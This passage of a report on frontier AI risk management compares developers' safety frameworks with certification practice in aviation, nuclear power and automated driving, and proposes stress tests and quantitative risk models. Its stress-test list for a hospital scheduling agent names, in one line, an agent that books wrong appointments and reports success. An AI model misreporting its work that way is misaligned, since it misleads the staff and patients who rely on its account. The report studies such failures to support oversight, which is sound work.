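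The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with careful private practices but a short framework would score badly. A company could also score well with thresholds set far too high. Small differences mean little, because the scoring involves judgement. If all the criteria had equal weight, raising three by 25 points each would add more than a point to a company's total, enough to reverse the order of OpenAI, at 33%, and Anthropic. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The assessment used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score doesn't describe its current policy.

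The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. Their findings about missing numbers are more informative than the totals, because readers can check them against the frameworks.

### Judgement and fixed numbers

Developers argue that the science is too young for fixed numbers. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic wants flexibility in how developers evaluate thresholds and argue for safety. A number chosen in advance can also turn out to be wrong. A threshold tied to SWE-bench Verified, for example, would have produced meaningless results because the benchmark had faulty tests and leaked answers.

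Anthropic also argues that fixed commitments by one company could backfire, because if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its policy therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* contrasts this with the original policy, in which Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

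Critics reply that flexibility leaves outsiders little to check. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises many people had relied on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that OpenAI's framework is not much of a commitment because it says so little about evaluations and levels of assurance. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

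The second version of OpenAI's framework also dropped the Low and Medium levels, keeping only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* admits that the lower levels may have had no practical effect, since every good model would reach Medium and everyone accepted releasing such models. But it argues that they helped people think about how dangerous a model was, on a scale from 0 to 4. Without them, a model just below High gets the same description as one far below it.

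Vague policies also make it hard to notice when a company lowers its standards. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The law may also encourage vagueness, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a company is less likely to violate a promise that contains no number.

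The nuclear laboratories' experience partly supports both sides. The National Academies say that a few M/U ratios can't convey everything an assessor needs, and that QMU can't replace experienced designers. But Eardley and colleagues expect those designers to put numbers on their judgement. They write that even with little data, it is generally possible to say whether an uncertainty is closer to a 65%, 90% or 99% confidence level.

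AI developers could report their safety margins without fixing their thresholds permanently or adopting numerical failure targets like those in other industries. For each dangerous-capability test, a company could publish the score, the current threshold, its allowance for each source of error, its confidence in each allowance and a record of every change. Where exact scores would help attackers, it could give them to a regulator or an outside reviewer instead. The allowances would often be rough guesses, and a precise-looking total could give false confidence. But outsiders could compare each guess with what the next model did, which they can't do with a phrase like "sufficiently far away".

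## How certification rules treat conditions beyond the test

Some regulators decide how far companies must look beyond their tests. Aviation authorities set a maximum rate for catastrophic failures, and nuclear regulators make operators examine conditions worse than a plant's designers planned for. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds that they set themselves. A model passes by staying below the threshold, whereas an aircraft or a reactor has to be reliable enough.

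### One failure in a billion hours

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that US aviation guidance from 1988 allows at most one failure per billion flight hours of a kind that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. Regulators based this limit on a rough calculation. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each.

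No practical test could confirm such a rate, so manufacturers calculate it. They draw a fault tree, which traces a disaster, such as the loss of all flight controls, back to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. They take each part's failure rate from laboratory tests and service records. Suppose a plane has three flight computers, any one of which can fly it, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If they fail independently, all three fail on one flight in a billion. But if 1% of each computer's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a shared power supply, all three fail on about one flight in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the target.

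Engineers search the design for causes that could make several parts fail together, and they keep cables and power supplies apart. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

These calculations don't include a failure rate for software. Instead, DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, prescribes how developers must work. For the most critical programs, they must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and show in tests that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

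IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar split. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates.

| Level | Failures when called on | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
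| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Suppose pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept an explosion at most once in 20,000 years. The emergency shutdown may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which calls for safety integrity level (SIL) 3 under IEC 61508. This failure rate covers only random hardware failures. For design mistakes, including all software faults, the standard recommends stricter development methods at higher levels. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

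Learned systems fit badly into this scheme. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and a good service record may not carry over to a retrained version. Backup copies of a network make the same mistakes, and separately trained networks may share many of them. Design analysis is also less useful, because nobody wrote a requirement for each thing the network learned. A network performs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a few tests can run all of its code while revealing almost nothing about its behaviour.

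Engineers can partly solve the problem by adding a simple conventional monitor that overrides the network. If the monitor fails once in 100,000 demands, the best rate in SIL 4, the pair can meet the aviation target even if the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. By the zero-failure bound, about 30,000 failure-free hours of testing would support that error rate, which is feasible. The calculation assumes that the monitor fails independently of the network and can recognise a dangerous error. An engineer can write a rule to detect when a plane is too low, but nobody has a comparably simple rule to detect when a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous.

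### Looking past the design condition

Nuclear regulators use numerical limits too. In the UK, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Operators must also show that a nuclear plant can withstand a list of specific events, called its design basis. The list includes equipment failures, such as a broken cooling pipe, and natural hazards, such as a flood expected once in 10,000 years. For each event, analysts make pessimistic assumptions, including that one piece of safety equipment fails at the same time. The plant passes if it would still cool its fuel and contain its radioactive material.

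At Fukushima, engineers had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the water reached about 14 metres. Four of the reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea. Once the water rose above that level, it flooded generators and electrical switchboards that served several reactors. Twelve of the site's 13 backup generators stopped working, and three reactors melted down.

Nuclear regulators call this kind of abrupt failure a cliff-edge effect. Since the accident, International Atomic Energy Agency standards have called for designers to analyse selected accidents more severe than the design basis, including some in which the fuel melts. Analysts may use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions for these accidents. The standards also call for enough safety margin to avoid cliff-edge effects.

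Europe applied a similar approach to its existing nuclear plants in the stress tests of 2011 and 2012. Operators in 15 EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine considered earthquakes and floods beyond the design basis and looked for the point at which each plant would lose an essential function. They then assumed that the plant lost its grid connection, then its backup generators, then its cooling water supply, however unlikely that was. At each stage, they estimated how long staff would have before the fuel was damaged. National regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries checked the regulators' work.

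The stress tests had no pass mark, but they produced specific findings. At four reactors in two countries, staff would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after a loss of all power or cooling. France later required a "hardened core" of equipment that would survive extreme events, including an extra protected generator for each reactor. The European Commission estimated that improvements across the EU would cost €10 billion to €25 billion.

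### A stress test for an AI agent

The same approach could work for an AI system. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to reschedule appointments, and the agent's developer has tested it on jobs of up to 500 appointments with at most one software tool failing. Testers could use a copy of the hospital's system so that no patient is affected.

1. They write down the design conditions: 500 appointments and one failed tool.
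2. They raise the severity until the agent fails, first with 1,000 and 2,000 appointments, then with more failed tools, then with both together.
3. They record how it fails. It might stop and ask for help, leave the job half done, or book the wrong appointments and report success.
4. They remove the safeguards one at a time, starting with the automatic check for errors, then the employee who approves changes, then the backup of the old schedule.
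5. They compare the time before the harm becomes hard to undo with the time staff need to respond. If patients receive wrong appointments after ten minutes and staff need 40 minutes to notice, the fallback is too slow.
6. They fix any cliff edge close to the design conditions and repeat the test after major updates.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to know how often severe conditions occur, which is a great advantage for new systems. It could also expose failures that tests of a single unit miss, such as the overload of remote operators during San Francisco's blackout.

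The main difficulty in stress-testing an AI agent is choosing which conditions to make worse. Engineers can measure a flood in metres and use a nuclear plant's drawings to work out what the water will reach. But an agent can fail because of an unusual combination of instructions that doesn't fit on any scale of severity, and an update can create a new cliff edge, where slightly worse conditions cause a much worse outcome. A stress test also doesn't show how much a company should spend on fixing the weaknesses it finds. That depends on how likely the conditions are, so the nuclear industry combines stress tests with estimates of probability.

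### From capability to probability of harm

AI developers usually set capability thresholds instead of limiting the probability and severity of harm directly. Ziosi and colleagues argue that these thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible, and often omit outside factors such as who might attack. Two models could have the same hacking score but pose very different risks if one is available to everyone and the other only to a few security firms.

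A particular level of safeguards is hard to justify without an estimate of risk. Developers also attach different consequences to their thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite Meta's 2025 framework, under which crossing a threshold could halt a model's release or development, and the Anthropic and OpenAI policies of that year, under which crossing one triggered specific protections. In US aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophes for every company.

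Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then gradually rise unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten successors can all pass even though the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

Analysts use quantitative risk modelling to try to connect capability to harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025 and that researchers have used for nine models of cyber risk. Analysts choose representative scenarios and break each into a sequence of events. They estimate the frequency or probability of each event without AI, then use benchmark scores and other evidence to estimate how AI changes it. They combine these estimates to calculate the overall risk.

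*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes a scenario about a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They use AI to help collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
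| Attacker gets into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Attacker locks important files before anyone notices | 20% | 30% |
| Company can't restore its files | 50% | 50% |
| Damaging attacks per year | 10 | about 34 |
| Expected loss at $200,000 each | $2 million | $6.75 million |

AI raises each of the first three figures by half, which more than triples the expected loss. A hacking benchmark may help to estimate the second and third steps, but the increase in the number of criminals attempting attacks must be estimated from other sources, such as usage data and incident reports. Uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to do harm, can help with the other steps. Analysts can also run the calculation thousands of times, drawing values from a plausible range for each step, to estimate tail risk (the probability of an exceptionally bad year) as well as the average loss.

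### Are the probabilities too uncertain to regulate by?

Small uncertainties at each step multiply. Suppose each of the three increases in the example could be between zero and 125%, instead of exactly 50%. The expected loss with AI could then range from $2 million to about $23 million. A single figure of $6.75 million would seem more precise than it is, a danger that Ziosi and colleagues raise about risk scores in general. A developer who wanted a favourable answer could also choose low values within each range.

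The problem is worse for harms without a historical record, such as people losing control of an AI system. Analysts must rely on experts' guesses and may leave out the scenario that happens. Other harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a probability and a loss.

Supporters of modelling can reply that a capability threshold relies on these guesses too. A developer who requires stronger safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks has assumed that the risk below 50% is acceptable. With a risk model, the developer has to write down the reasons for that assumption, so others can challenge them.

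Even a wide range can be enough for some decisions. If a regulator's limit were $50 million a year, the model in the example would be acceptable anywhere in its range, but with a limit of $10 million, the regulator would need better evidence. If better backups halved the share of companies that can't restore their files, they would halve the expected loss wherever it fell in the range, so a regulator could justify requiring them without knowing the exact risk.

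The history of nuclear power supports both the objection and the reply. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of severe accidents from fault trees and similar diagrams. Reviewers found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and the commission stopped treating its overall risk figure as reliable. But the study also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. In 1979, a small leak and a series of mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Official inquiries then recommended using such studies more.

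For cybercrime, where companies and insurers have records to check estimates against, regulators could reasonably set numerical limits and require developers to report ranges. For an unprecedented catastrophe, estimates are too weak to certify that a risk is below one in a million, though they can still help show which safeguards matter most.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The new international rules for driverless cars rely mainly on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They don't rely on a numerical failure target or a fixed set of tests. Ziosi and colleagues question how well safety cases suit advanced AI, because a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

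A UN forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have audited safety procedures, show that their tests and simulations are credible, and monitor the cars in use. But the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft of the global version. According to a meeting report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

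The rules come in two versions. One, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation. Each country may adopt it into its own law in whole or in part (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't do so.

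Both versions require a car that can't safely continue to reach a "mitigated risk condition", which normally means standing still with the parking brake on. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises proposed guidance, the requirements cover when a car must reach this condition but not how or where. The examples include driving to the nearest parking space, pulling onto the shoulder, and stopping in the lane, which could block an ambulance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering standards body SAE pointed out in April 2026 that manufacturers need not report cases in which a car reaches this condition in an unsafe place. Regulators could therefore miss the kind of failure that crash statistics also leave out.

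Whether anyone tests the fallback in severe conditions depends largely on the authority that assesses the car. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the car to drive itself. One assessor could therefore run something like a nuclear stress test while another stayed within the domain.

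Officials are still working on these gaps. In October 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them, according to working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In another paper, the UK raised the possibility of new requirements for how a car behaves when remote support doesn't arrive, a problem San Francisco's blackout exposed ten months earlier.

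### National and European rules

The EU has more specific tests for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lets manufacturers seek approval to sell such cars in unlimited numbers, whereas an earlier scheme for driverless vehicles allowed only 1,500 of each type a year. The car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in its path. Testers take the smallest object the car is meant to detect and place it behind curves, on ramps and in parking spaces. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can demand further scenarios within the operational design domain.

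The parking rules also require the car to go straight to a safe state when it recognises damage or misuse. This wouldn't help a car that doesn't recognise what has happened, like the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. A test of the fallback should therefore include damage that the car's sensors may miss.

China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if a car signals a person to take over and the person doesn't respond, the car must carry out a manoeuvre to reduce the risk and be able to change lanes while doing so.

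The United States doesn't yet have federal performance standards for automated driving, so no federal standard tests a driverless car's fallback. NHTSA said in June 2026 that it was developing such standards, according to Vimal (2026), and in July that it was speeding up the work, according to Streetsblog. Many of its current proposals adapt older standards to cars without drivers. Sidley (2026) counted eight such rulemakings, covering ten standards, on the government's July agenda. One proposal would remove the requirement for hand- and foot-operated brake controls in cars that only a computer can drive, but keep the limits on stopping distance.

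NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for manufacturers and is taking comments until at least 31 July 2027. The possible chapters listed in the October working papers include emergency responders, remote assistance and road works, which closely match the failures of 2025 and 2026.

A binding standard would be harder to write, because US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective. If NHTSA published an exact test, such as a flooded lane with 20 cm of water, manufacturers could tune their cars to that depth. NHTSA could instead publish the range of depths and a definition of a safe stop, then choose the test depth at random. To pass, a car would have to respond safely at that depth. Testers could then add water until the car failed, and publish the depth at which it failed and what it did.
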